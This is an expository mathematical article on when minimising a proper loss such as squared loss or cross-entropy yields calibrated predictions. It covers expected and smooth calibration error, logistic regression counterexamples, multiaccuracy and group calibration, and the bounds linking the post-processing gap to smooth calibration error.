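# When does minimising a proper loss guarantee a calibrated predictor?

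## What are proper losses and calibration, and how is calibration error measured?

A probabilistic predictor assigns probabilities to uncertain outcomes, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain or a 10 per cent risk of heart disease. It is calibrated if those probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. Most modern predictors are trained by adjusting a model until its loss, the average penalty on examples, is low. The usual losses are proper, which means roughly that a forecaster who knows the true probability does best by reporting it. Training with a proper loss produces a calibrated predictor under some conditions but not others, though many practitioners believe that calibration follows from properness. Identifying those conditions requires exact definitions of proper loss and calibration, and a sound way to measure how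 far a predictor is from calibration, which is harder to devise than it may seem.

### Proper losses

Let x be an input and y a label, either 0 or 1, with (x, y) drawn from some distribution. A predictor f assigns each x a number f(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that y = 1. The ground-truth predictor f*(x) = E[y|x] gives the actual probability. We do not observe f*, because the data contain labels rather than probabilities. A loss function ℓ(y, v) therefore compares the prediction v with the label y. The population loss of f is the expectation E[ℓ(y, f(x))] over the whole distribution, rather than the average over a training sample.

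A loss is proper if, whenever the label is 1 with probability p, predicting v = p minimises the expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. For the squared loss (y − v)² the expected loss is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p),

and only v = p brings the first term to zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression and neural classifiers, charges log(1/v) when the label is 1 and log(1/(1 − v)) when it is 0. For p strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of its expected value with respect to v is

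(v − p) / (v(1 − v)),

which is negative below p and positive above it, so p is again the only minimiser. Some natural penalties fail the test. Under the absolute loss |y − v| the expected loss is p + v(1 − 2p), a straight line in v. If the chance of rain is 0.2, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.2 expects a loss of 0.32, and one who reports 0 expects 0.20.

The subject began with worry about that kind of gaming. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing verification schemes encouraged weather forecasters to state whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. He proposed a score that sums the squared errors over the possible outcomes, which for rain and no rain is twice the squared loss above. He illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, in a period when it rained three times out of ten. A forecaster who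 cannot tell the occasions apart does best by saying 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42. The forecasts as issued scored 0.19. Statisticians developed the idea as the theory of proper scoring rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general characterisation of these rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and by 1971 Savage was using them as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

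Averaging the squared-loss identity over all inputs splits the population loss in two:

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + E[f*(x)(1 − f*(x))].

The last term is noise in the labels, which no predictor can remove. Other proper losses have a similar minimum, the expected loss of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, calls this minimum the entropy associated with the loss. Its negative is always a convex function, which matters when the theory is extended beyond squared loss. Since f appears only in the first term, f* minimises the loss over all predictors. Over a smaller family, the minimiser is the member closest to f* in mean square. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that the same is true of any proper loss,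 with a notion of distance that depends on the loss. They also point out that a squared loss of 0.25 could mean either that the labels really are coin flips or that they follow a deterministic pattern too complicated for the model family.

### Calibration and accuracy

A predictor f is perfectly calibrated if E[y | f(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the example of a weather forecaster, for whom 30 per cent of the events assigned a probability of 30 per cent should occur in the long run. The ground truth f* is perfectly calibrated because each input with f*(x) = v has label 1 with probability v, so label 1 occurs with frequency v across all such inputs.

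Many worse predictors also meet it. Suppose patients come in two equally common types, A and B, and 20 per cent of type A and 80 per cent of type B have a disease. Three predictors compare as follows.

| Predictor | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Squared loss | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | yes |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| Overconfident | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 | no |

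The base-rate predictor gives every patient 0.5. It is calibrated, because half of the patients have the disease, but it is wrong about each type taken separately and useless for deciding whom to treat. The overconfident predictor comes within 0.01 of the best possible loss but is miscalibrated, since only 80 per cent of the patients who receive 0.9 are ill. So neither low loss nor calibration implies the other.

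Calibration lets a person act on predictions as if they were the true probabilities. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without one on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true probability of rain should carry the umbrella when it is at least 10 per cent, and someone who has only a calibrated forecast should apply the same rule to the forecast, however crude it is. Without calibration, this rule can lead to the wrong decision. If a forecaster predicts a 5 per cent chance of rain on days when it rains 20 per cent of the time, a person who trusts the forecast leaves the umbrella at home and has an expected loss of 0.18, when taking it would have reduced that to 0.08.

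### Expected calibration error

No trained predictor is perfectly calibrated, so the useful question is how large the error is. The loss itself will not serve as the measure. If every label is a fair coin flip, the constant prediction 1/2 is perfectly calibrated and still has a squared loss of 0.25. The standard choice in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE(f) = E[ |E[y|f(x)] − f(x)| ].

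The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a prediction and the fraction of inputs given that prediction whose outcome is 1. The overconfident predictor above has an ECE of 0.1.

ECE is discontinuous in the predictions. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, show this with two equally likely inputs, a and b, where a always has label 0 and b always has label 1. The predictor that outputs 1/2 on both is perfectly calibrated, with ECE 0. If the prediction on a is lowered to 1/2 − ε and the prediction on b is raised to 1/2 + ε, the two inputs no longer share a prediction, so their labels are no longer averaged together. Each prediction now differs from its label by 1/2 − ε, which is therefore the ECE. With ε = 0.001, ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, even though the change slightly reduces the squared loss.

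Błasiok and colleagues argue that this case resembles an ordinary neural network, whose output is likely to differ for every input, and that ECE probably overstates such a network's distance from calibration by a wide margin. Distinct outputs also make ECE impossible to estimate in general from a finite sample, because estimating E[y | f(x) = v] takes several examples with exactly the same prediction v. Practitioners instead sort predictions into bins and compare the average prediction with the average outcome in each bin, but the result then depends on the bins. In the two-point example with equal-width bins, an odd number of bins puts both predictions in the middle bin, where the errors cancel and the binned ECE is 0. An even number separates the predictions at 1/2, and the binned ECE is close to 1/2. Błasiok and colleagues cite two empirical studies of real models in which changing the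 number of bins could change which of two models appeared better calibrated.

### Smooth calibration error

Rewriting ECE shows where the jump comes from. As Gopalan and Hu prove, ECE(f) is the largest value of

E[(y − f(x)) h(f(x))]

over all functions h from [0,1] to [−1,1]. One can think of h as a bet on the direction of the error at each prediction. The best bet is +1 wherever the predictions are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. In the two-point example this means −1 just below 1/2 and +1 just above it, and an h that leaps from −1 to +1 across a gap of 2ε can turn an arbitrarily small difference in predictions into a large score.

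The remedy is to forbid such leaps. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and 1-Lipschitz if that multiple is 1. The smooth calibration error, smCE(f), is the largest value of the same expectation when h ranges only over 1-Lipschitz functions from [0,1] to [−1,1]. In the two-point example the expectation works out to

½(½ − ε) · [h(½ + ε) − h(½ − ε)],

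and the bracket can now be no larger than 2ε. So smCE is ε(½ − ε), roughly ε/2. For ε = 0.001 that is about 0.0005, against an ECE of 0.499.

The same reasoning works for any predictor. If the predictions change by d on average, so does the factor y − f(x), which changes smCE by at most d because h never exceeds 1 in size. The factor h(f(x)) also changes by at most d on average, because h is 1-Lipschitz, and this adds at most another d because y − f(x) never exceeds 1 in size. smCE therefore changes by at most 2d. It is still a test of calibration, since it equals zero exactly when f is perfectly calibrated. A linear program can compute it on a finite sample.

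The idea predates its use in machine learning and comes from the problem of forecasting against an adversary. In 1998 Foster and Vohra studied a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day while an adversary chooses the outcomes. They showed that the forecaster can drive the average calibration error to zero, but only by randomising. An adversary who can work out tomorrow's forecast can prevent this by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Kakade and Foster introduced the smooth version in 2008 under the name "weak calibration", partly to remove the discontinuity and partly to find out what a forecaster can achieve without randomising.

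### Distance from calibration

A calibration measure can be continuous and still arbitrary, so Błasiok and colleagues propose a reference to check measures against. They define the distance between two predictors f and g as the average absolute difference in their predictions, E|f(x) − g(x)|. The true distance from calibration is the distance from f to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor on the same inputs. In the two-point example it is at most ε, because the constant predictor 1/2 is calibrated and within ε of f. ECE is also a distance from f to a calibrated predictor, the one that replaces each output v with the observed frequency E[y | f(x) = v], but that predictor need not be the nearest. In the example, this replacement moves the predictions to 0 and 1, although moving them to 1/2 would be enough to calibrate them.

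The true distance depends on the inputs, whereas ECE, smCE and the usual losses depend only on pairs of predictions and labels. An example from Gopalan and Hu, with numbers filled in here, shows why this is a problem. A predictor outputs 0.375 on half of the inputs and 0.625 on the other half, and in each half the labels are evenly split between 0 and 1. In one case, every label is a fair coin flip regardless of the input. The constant 1/2 is then the only calibrated predictor, so the true distance is 0.125. In the other case, the prediction equals the true probability of label 1 on 80 per cent of the inputs. Of the remaining 20 per cent, half always have label 1 and received 0.375, and the other half always have label 0 and received 0.625. Changing the predictions on just those inputs to 1/2 gives a calibrated predictor, and the average change is only 0.025. The predictions and labels have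 the same joint distribution in both cases, so no measure computed from them can distinguish the two.

For this reason Błasiok and colleagues define a lower and an upper distance from calibration. These are the smallest and the largest true distance among all combinations of inputs, predictor and distribution that would produce the same joint distribution of predictions and labels. It is the lower distance that smCE tracks, and the relation is linear:

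½ · (lower distance) ≤ smCE(f) ≤ 2 · (lower distance).

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, have since described the lower distance more simply, as the earth mover's distance from the joint distribution of predictions and labels to the nearest perfectly calibrated distribution. This is the least average distance that probability mass must move, in the prediction or the label, to turn the first distribution into the second.

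The guarantee for the true distance is much weaker. The upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower distance, so an smCE of 0.001 only guarantees that the true distance is between 0.0005 and about 0.18. The square root is unavoidable for any measure that uses only predictions and labels. A small smCE also doesn't protect someone who acts on a sharp threshold, because every prediction can be just on the wrong side of 1/2 while the smCE is still near zero.

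### Post-processing and the question of restricted training

A post-processing of f is a predictor κ∘f, where κ is a function from [0,1] to [0,1] that depends only on the prediction. Brier recommended one in 1950. He tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecaster gave a probability of 80 per cent or more, it rained only half of the time. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, which requires no new knowledge of the weather. The map that sends each v to E[y | f(x) = v] always produces a calibrated predictor. Under a strictly proper loss, it also lowers the loss whenever f is miscalibrated, which links calibration to the loss without reference to f*. In the table of patients, this map turns the overconfident predictor into the ground truth and reduces the squared loss from 0.17 to 0.16. However, the map can be very steep. In the two-point example it must send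 1/2 − ε to 0 and 1/2 + ε to 1, which gives a slope of 1/(2ε), so a κ with a modest Lipschitz constant could not do it.

The predictor f* minimises the population loss over all predictors and is calibrated, but this does not guarantee that a trained model is calibrated. Training searches a restricted family, such as decision trees of limited depth or neural networks of a fixed architecture, which is unlikely to contain f*. It also relies on methods like stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps and can only be expected to reach an approximate local minimum. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) asked which minimal conditions on the model family and the training procedure guarantee that optimising a proper loss leaves only a small calibration error. They ignored the difference between a training sample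 and the population, which they consider reasonable when data are plentiful.

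## Why can the best predictor in a model family be miscalibrated?

Logistic regression is the usual test case for the belief that minimising a proper loss produces calibration. With one feature x, it predicts f(x) = σ(a + bx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any real number into a probability. Training chooses a and b to minimise log loss (cross-entropy). Older versions of *Probability calibration*, a page in the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, said that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes Log loss". Błasiok and colleagues cite this claim as an example of the folklore and point out that it is false in general.

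The current scikit-learn guide is worded more carefully. It describes logistic regression as "more likely to return well calibrated predictions by itself", and now attributes this to the model's canonical link, a technical match between σ and log loss. It adds that the model in its demonstration plot is well specified, meaning that the data follow the kind of curve the model can represent. Being well specified matters more than having a canonical link.

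### A counterexample with overlapping classes

Błasiok and colleagues refute the folklore with a counterexample that has a single feature, x. Half of the examples have label 0, with x spread uniformly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1, with x spread uniformly between −1 and 3. Every input below −1 therefore has label 0, and every input above 1 has label 1. Between −1 and 1, where half of the inputs lie, the two labels are equally likely. The true probability of label 1, f*, is therefore a step function with values 0, 1/2 and 1, which no logistic curve can reproduce.

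To find the best logistic curve, note that the example is symmetric, so a = 0. Setting the derivative of the population log loss with respect to b to zero gives

E[x σ(bx)] = E[xy].

The right-hand side is 1/2, because half of the labels are 1 and x averages 1 among them. The left-hand side rises from 0 at b = 0 towards 0.625 as b grows, and it reaches 1/2 at b ≈ 1.45. Log loss is convex in a and b, so this is the global minimum on the full distribution, and any miscalibration can't be due to a poor optimiser or a small sample.

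The fitted curve gives the wrong probability almost everywhere. It predicts 0.70 at x = 0.6, where the true probability is 0.5, and 0.85 at x = 1.2, where the true probability is 1. Since no two inputs share a prediction, the ECE is the average gap between f and f*, which is 0.12. The smooth calibration error (smCE) is only 0.012. Predictions are too high below 0.19, too low between 0.19 and 0.5, too high between 0.5 and 0.81, and too low above 0.81. A 1-Lipschitz function h cannot change fast enough to follow these reversals closely, so the errors largely cancel. Błasiok and colleagues call the model severely miscalibrated, which is fair by ECE but hard to reconcile with smCE, the measure they prefer.

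The only calibrated predictor in the family is the constant 1/2, which has b = 0. Any other constant would miss the base rate. Any nonzero slope gives each input its own prediction, so the predictor would be calibrated only if it equalled f*, which is not in the family. Minimising the loss selects the fitted curve over the constant, because the curve has a log loss of 0.424 and the constant has a log loss of 0.693. The curve separates the two classes, which lowers the loss by far more than its inaccurate probabilities raise it. Replacing every prediction with the observed frequency would lower the loss further, to 0.347, but logistic regression cannot do this because the corrected curve is no longer logistic.

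### What holds at the minimum

The member of the family closest to f* need not be calibrated, then. What it does satisfy follows from setting derivatives to zero. Suppose that there are several features x₁, …, x_k, and write f(x) = σ(g(x)), where g(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k is the logit. The log loss on one example is

ln(1 + e^g) − yg,

and its derivative with respect to g is σ(g) − y, which is just f(x) − y. At the minimum, therefore,

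E[f(x) − y] = 0 and E[x_j (f(x) − y)] = 0 for every feature x_j.

The first equation implies that the average prediction equals the base rate, and the second implies that the errors are uncorrelated with each feature. When a feature is an indicator, such as 1 for women and 0 for men, the two equations together make the average prediction within each category equal that category's base rate.

Actuaries call the first equation the balance property, since it makes the total of the predicted insurance claims match the total actually paid. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, credits the result to Nelder and Wedderburn and stresses that it holds whatever process generated the data. It therefore holds even for a badly wrong model. It does depend on the canonical link, the pairing of loss and curve that makes the derivative f(x) − y. With other pairings, the errors have unequal weights in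 the equations, so their plain average need not be zero. A penalty on the size of the model's weights also changes the equations, which is why scikit-learn guarantees balance only for the unpenalised model.

*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) shows the value and limits of these equations with data on workers' compensation claims, where the models predict a cost instead of a probability. The average claim in the training data was about 13,000, and a model with a non-canonical link predicted about 1,300 too little on average. A model with a canonical link had an average error of exactly zero on the same data, both overall and for men and women separately. But its largest predictions tended to be too high. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that global balance is only the equation for the intercept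 b₀ and does not ensure balance among customers who receive similar predictions.

A predictor is calibrated when E[(y − f(x)) h(f(x))] = 0 for every bounded function h of the prediction. The equations for logistic regression imply this condition for constant h. They also make the errors uncorrelated with the logit, because the logit is a weighted sum of the features. In general, they do not imply the condition for other functions of the prediction.

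Platt scaling, a common recalibration method, replaces the logit g with Ag + B and chooses A and B to minimise log loss. Applied to the best logistic model on the same distribution, it changes nothing, because the result would also be a logistic model and none has lower log loss. In the example of the overlapping classes, the ECE would stay at 0.12.

Computer scientists call the same equations multiaccuracy. A predictor f is multiaccurate for a collection of functions if E[c(x)(y − f(x))] is close to zero for every function c in the collection. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) treats this as the first-order condition for minimising squared or logistic loss over weighted sums of the functions, so ordinary regression achieves it. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) recommend multiaccuracy because it takes little computation and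 is easy to achieve, but warn that a model trained this way "will not likely be calibrated as is". In their geometric description, if the errors are exactly uncorrelated with every c, then f and f* have the same projection onto the space that the functions span, but may differ outside it.

### How to construct counterexamples

This freedom yields a recipe for making logistic regression fail. Averaging the log loss over the population gives

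E[ln(1 + e^(g(x)))] − E[y g(x)],

and since g is a weighted sum of the features, the labels enter only through E[y] and the products E[y x_j]. If two distributions share the same inputs and the same values of those averages, every logistic model has the same loss on both.

We can build a counterexample from any logistic model f. We choose a shift d(x) with E[d(x)] = 0 and E[d(x) x_j] = 0 for every feature x_j, and let the true probability be f*(x) = f(x) + d(x), with d small enough to keep f* between 0 and 1. Then f satisfies the first-order equations, and because the loss is convex, f minimises it among logistic models. If f gives each input a different prediction, its ECE is the average absolute value of d.

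The smallest interesting case has three equally likely inputs, −1, 0 and 1, and the logistic model σ(2x). Shifts to the three probabilities in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1 sum to zero and are uncorrelated with x. The largest such shifts that raise the outer two probabilities give the following.

| x | Logistic prediction | Shift | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.119 | +0.119 | 0.238 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.238 | 0.262 |
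| 1 | 0.881 | +0.119 | 1.000 |

The best logistic model predicts 0.5 for a group in which 26 per cent have label 1. Its ECE is 0.159. To compute its smCE, note that the best bet h rises on both sides of the middle prediction as steeply as the Lipschitz condition allows, by 0.381 on each side. This gives

(0.119/3) · (0.381 + 0.381) ≈ 0.030.

By both measures the miscalibration is worse than in the example of the overlapping classes.

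It is also easier to correct. With overlapping classes, the map from predictions to observed frequencies has to jump from 0 to 1/2 and then from 1/2 to 1. Here the map sends 0.119 to 0.238, 0.5 to 0.262 and 0.881 to 1, which a function whose slope never exceeds 2 can do. Applying that function to the predictions recovers the true probabilities and reduces the log loss from 0.475 to 0.375.

We cannot tell from the log loss of 0.475 alone that this reduction is available. The model would have the same loss if the true probabilities were 0.119, 0.5 and 0.881, which would make it perfectly calibrated. Shrinking the shift or reversing its sign also leaves the fitted model and its loss unchanged, although the ECE varies between 0 and 0.159.

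Errors of this shape also occur in practice. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* mentions the risk of a car accident by age, which is high for young drivers, falls in middle age and rises again later. A logistic model with age as its only feature can produce a curve that rises or one that falls, but not one that falls and then rises. Adding the square of age would help, because training would then make the errors uncorrelated with that feature too. In the three-point example, adding x² would remove the error completely. With a richer set of inputs, a finite list of features generally leaves other shifts that the model cannot detect.

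Replacing σ with a better curve cannot always achieve calibration while keeping the guarantees about the features. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives an example with two binary features where no single-index model (a single increasing function applied to a weighted sum of the features) is both multiaccurate and calibrated. Recalibrating a logistic model afterwards would make it calibrated but introduce new errors correlated with a feature.

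### Closeness to the true probabilities

These failures disappear if the model is well specified. When f* is a logistic function of the features, it belongs to the family, so the minimiser is f*, which is calibrated. Scikit-learn's demonstration is an example, since its data were generated from a linear mechanism that matches the model. With one feature and a nonzero slope, the model must be well specified to be calibrated, because it gives different inputs different predictions. With several features, different inputs can share a logit, so calibration requires only the slightly weaker condition that the frequency of label 1 among all inputs with logit t is σ(t).

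Few real models are exactly right, but a model that is nearly right is also nearly calibrated. Suppose that the squared loss of f exceeds that of f* by ε. By the decomposition of squared loss, ε = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²]. The frequency of label 1 among inputs with a given prediction is the average of f* over those inputs, so the calibration error at that prediction is the average of f* − f over them. Averaging lets positive and negative differences cancel and can never make them larger. Hence

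ECE(f) = E[ |E[f*(x) − f(x) | f(x)]| ] ≤ E[ |f*(x) − f(x)| ] ≤ √ε,

where the last step holds because the average of a non-negative quantity is at most the square root of the average of its square.

The bound needs no assumption about the family or the training method. In the three-point example, ε is 0.028, so the ECE can be at most 0.169, and its actual value is 0.159. No better bound in terms of ε alone is possible, because if every label is a fair coin flip, the constant prediction 1/2 + δ has an excess loss of δ² and an ECE of δ. For log loss with natural logarithms, the excess is at least twice the mean squared distance from f*, by Pinsker's inequality, so the bound is √(ε/2).

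The bound on ECE is the square root of the gap between the predictor's squared loss and the lowest that any predictor could achieve, so guaranteeing an ECE of at most 0.01 requires a gap of at most 0.0001.

### Calibration within groups

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a version of this bound for subgroups. They studied when training without a fairness constraint produces scores that mean the same thing for people of different races or genders. They define the calibration gap as the average of |f(x) − E[y | f(x), A]|, where A is the group a person belongs to. This compares each prediction with the frequency of label 1 among people in the same group who have the same prediction.

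Their benchmark is the predictor that outputs the true probability of the outcome given both x and A. If the squared loss of f exceeds the benchmark's by ε, their theorem bounds the calibration gap by 4√ε. The factor of 4 comes from the sufficiency gap, which the theorem also bounds and which measures how much the group reveals about the outcome once the score is known. For calibration alone, their proof gives √ε by the same averaging argument as before.

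The guarantee is weaker for a single group, because a small group can contain most of the error. If the group makes up a fraction q of the population, the bound becomes √(ε/q). For example, if the excess loss ε is 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01 for the whole population and at most 0.1 for a group that makes up 1 per cent of it.

For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split ε into three parts. The first is how far training falls short of the best member of the family, and the second is how far that member falls short of the best predictor based on x. The third is the loss from not knowing A, which vanishes if the features already determine the group. More data can remove only the first part. Their conclusion that calibration is a routine result of unconstrained learning therefore applies only to rich families with informative features. They also construct a problem in which the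 excess loss falls like 1/n with n training examples while the calibration gap shrinks no faster than 1/√n, whatever the learning algorithm, so the square root is unavoidable here too.

They tested the idea with logistic regression on the Adult dataset, which records 14 demographic features of 48,842 people and whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They divided the scores into ten bands and compared the outcomes of different groups within each band. The confidence intervals for men and women overlapped in every band, as did those for racial groups, even when they withheld group membership from the model. This is good evidence that a score meant much the same for each group, but weaker evidence of calibration, since a score could be wrong by the same amount for everyone. When they removed features or strengthened the penalty on the weights, the log loss and the sufficiency gap rose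 together, as one would expect from the theorem. They could not check the bound itself, because measuring the excess loss requires knowing the true probabilities.

### Why closeness is more than calibration needs

A small excess loss is sufficient for calibration, but not necessary. The base-rate predictor for the two types of patient has an excess squared loss of 0.09, so the bound guarantees only that its ECE is at most 0.3, but its actual ECE is zero. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that predicting each group's average outcome is perfectly calibrated for every group, but they call it pathological because it ignores all other differences between people.

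The reason is that the excess loss mixes two kinds of error. Let c(x) = E[y | f(x)] be the observed frequency among inputs that share the prediction f(x). Then

E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] = E[(f(x) − c(x))²] + E[(c(x) − f*(x))²].

The first term on the right measures how far f's predictions are from the true probability of the outcome among inputs that receive the same prediction, and it is zero exactly when f is calibrated. The second term comes from giving the same prediction to inputs whose true probabilities differ. The base-rate predictor's excess of 0.09 is entirely in the second term, while the excess of the two logistic models is entirely in the first.

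The first term is exactly the squared loss that unrestricted post-processing of f could remove, so reducing it requires no new information about the inputs. Reducing the second term can require new features or a much larger model, and a family without them may never come close to f*.

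## Which condition on a predictor is equivalent to calibration?

Post-processing can lower the squared loss of any miscalibrated predictor, and it can never lower that of a calibrated one. The same holds for every strictly proper loss, which gives a test of calibration that does not involve f*. Błasiok and colleagues state it as follows. For a strictly proper loss ℓ, a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if

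E[ℓ(y, f(x))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, κ(f(x)))]

for every function κ from [0,1] to [0,1].

### Proof of the exact equivalence

If f is calibrated, then among the inputs with prediction v, the label is 1 with probability v. Since ℓ is proper, replacing v with κ(v) cannot lower the expected loss on those inputs, whatever κ is. Averaging over v gives the inequality.

Now suppose that f is miscalibrated, and let κ(v) = E[y | f(x) = v], the actual frequency of label 1 among inputs with prediction v. Because the loss is strictly proper, predicting κ(v) on these inputs has a lower expected loss than predicting v whenever κ(v) ≠ v. This inequality holds on a set of inputs with positive probability, so replacing each prediction v with κ(v) lowers the overall expected loss.

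Only the second half of the equivalence, that a predictor is calibrated if no post-processing lowers its expected loss, requires the loss to be strictly proper. For example, the loss that is 1 when the prediction is on the wrong side of 1/2 and 0 otherwise is proper but not strictly proper. A predictor that gives patients 0.1 and 0.9 when their true risks are 0.2 and 0.8 is overconfident and therefore miscalibrated, but its expected loss is 0.2, and no post-processing can lower it.

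Testing one strictly proper loss, such as squared loss, is enough. If no κ lowers the squared loss of f, then f is calibrated, so by the first half of the proof no κ lowers any other proper loss.

Foster and Vohra proved a similar result in 1998 for forecasting against an adversary. They used the squared loss and expressed calibration in terms of swap regret, which is the most a forecaster could have gained in hindsight by replacing predictions according to a fixed rule. They needed only rules that change one prediction v₀ to another value w₀ and leave the others alone, because the loss is a sum over prediction values. If some rule κ lowers the total, it lowers the contribution of at least one value, and changing that value alone also lowers the total. These rules are not enough when the predictions form a continuum, because any single value then has probability zero and κ must change many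 values at once.

### Calibration and refinement

The equivalence corresponds to a split of the expected loss into two terms. Let H(p) be the expected loss from predicting p when the label is 1 with probability p, and let D(p, v) be the extra expected loss from predicting v instead. Properness means that D is never negative, and strict properness means that it is zero only when v = p. As before, let c(x) = E[y | f(x)] be the observed frequency among inputs that share a prediction. Then

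E[ℓ(y, f(x))] = E[H(c(x))] + E[D(c(x), f(x))].

The term with H is the refinement term, and the term with D is the calibration term. Gopalan and Hu derive the formula from the convex function −H. D is the Bregman divergence of −H, which is the height of the function above its tangent line. For squared loss, D(p, v) is (p − v)², and for cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

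As with squared loss, the calibration term equals the largest reduction in loss from unrestricted post-processing. Replacing each prediction with c(x) removes this term, and no κ can reduce the loss further, because κ must give the same output for all inputs that share a prediction. The overconfident predictor's squared loss of 0.17 is the sum of a refinement term of 0.16 and a calibration term of 0.01.

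For squared loss, the calibration term is the average of (c(x) − f(x))², while ECE is the average of |c(x) − f(x)|. Because these differences never exceed 1 in size,

ECE(f)² ≤ calibration term ≤ ECE(f).

### Restricting the post-processing

An approximate version of the equivalence that allowed every κ would therefore track ECE and share its discontinuity. In the two-point example, the predictor outputs 1/2 − ε on an input with label 0 and 1/2 + ε on an input with label 1. The calibration term is (1/2 − ε)², which is the predictor's entire loss however small ε is, and only a very steep κ could remove it.

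Błasiok and colleagues argue that we should not expect a neural network to compute such abrupt functions. In general, we also cannot check the condition from data, because if every prediction in a finite sample is distinct, some κ maps each prediction to its label and reduces the loss on the sample to zero, whether or not the predictor is calibrated.

They therefore allow only those κ for which the change κ(v) − v is a 1-Lipschitz function of v. The post-processing gap of f is the largest reduction in squared loss that these functions can achieve:

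gap(f) = E[(y − f(x))²] − inf E[(y − κ(f(x)))²],

where the infimum is over all allowed κ.

The restriction allows exactly the non-decreasing functions κ whose slope never exceeds 2. For two predictions u < v, κ(v) − κ(u) equals v − u plus the difference between the changes κ(v) − v and κ(u) − u. That difference is at most v − u in absolute value, so κ(v) − κ(u) lies between 0 and 2(v − u). These functions can move predictions closer together, or even map them all to one value, and they can spread predictions apart by a factor of up to 2, but they can't reverse the order of any two.

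### The gap and the smooth calibration error

The central theorem of Błasiok and colleagues is that for every predictor and every distribution,

smCE(f)² ≤ gap(f) ≤ 2·smCE(f).

Both inequalities come from expanding a square. For the upper bound, take any allowed κ and write κ(v) = v + η(v). The function η is 1-Lipschitz, and its values lie between −1 and 1 because v and κ(v) are both between 0 and 1. The loss after post-processing is

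E[(y − f(x) − η(f(x)))²] = E[(y − f(x))²] − 2E[(y − f(x))η(f(x))] + E[η(f(x))²].

The reduction in loss is therefore

2E[(y − f(x))η(f(x))] − E[η(f(x))²].

The first expectation is at most smCE(f), because η is one of the functions over which smCE takes its maximum. The second is not negative. So no allowed κ can lower the loss by more than 2·smCE(f).

For the lower bound, take any 1-Lipschitz function h with values between −1 and 1, and let

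β = E[(y − f(x))h(f(x))].

We may assume that β is not negative, since otherwise −h would serve in place of h. A positive β means that moving the predictions in the direction of h should reduce the loss, but it does not settle how far to move them. Suppose that we replace each prediction v with v + s·h(v), for a step size s between 0 and 1. By the same expansion, the loss falls by

2sβ − s²E[h(f(x))²] ≥ 2sβ − s²,

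where the inequality holds because h² never exceeds 1. The right-hand side is largest at s = β, where it equals β². A full step, with s = 1, would guarantee a reduction of only 2β − 1, which is negative whenever β is below 1/2.

If v + βh(v) falls outside the interval from 0 to 1, we move it to the nearer endpoint. Since y is 0 or 1, this never takes the prediction further from the label, so it can't raise the loss. The resulting function is still non-decreasing with slope at most 2, so it is allowed. Hence gap(f) ≥ β² for every h, and taking the largest possible β gives gap(f) ≥ smCE(f)².

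### How tight the bounds are

Neither constant can be improved. The earlier example of fair coin flips and the constant prediction 1/2 + ε shows this for the lower bound. The best h is the constant −1, so smCE is ε. The best κ sends every prediction to 1/2 and removes all the excess loss, so the gap is ε², the square of smCE.

The two-point example shows that the factor of 2 in the upper bound is needed. The best allowed κ doubles the distance between the two predictions, moving them to 1/2 − 2ε and 1/2 + 2ε. For ε below 1/4, the gap is

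(1/2 − ε)² − (1/2 − 2ε)² = ε − 3ε².

The smCE is ε/2 − ε², so the ratio of the gap to smCE approaches 2 as ε shrinks.

The table also includes the two miscalibrated logistic regressions, one fitted to overlapping classes and the other to three equally likely inputs. Its last column shows how much the squared loss could fall if κ were unrestricted.

| Predictor | smCE² | Gap | 2·smCE | Unrestricted reduction |
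|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, prediction 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two points, ε = 0.001 | 0.00000025 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.249 |
| Logistic, overlapping classes | 0.00014 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Logistic, three points | 0.0009 | 0.028 | 0.061 | 0.028 |

In the three-point example, the map that restores the true probabilities has a slope below 2 and is therefore allowed, so the gap is the whole calibration term:

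(0.119² + 0.238² + 0.119²)/3 ≈ 0.028.

When the classes overlap, an allowed κ can only replace the ideal map's two jumps with ramps, and it achieves about three fifths of the possible reduction.

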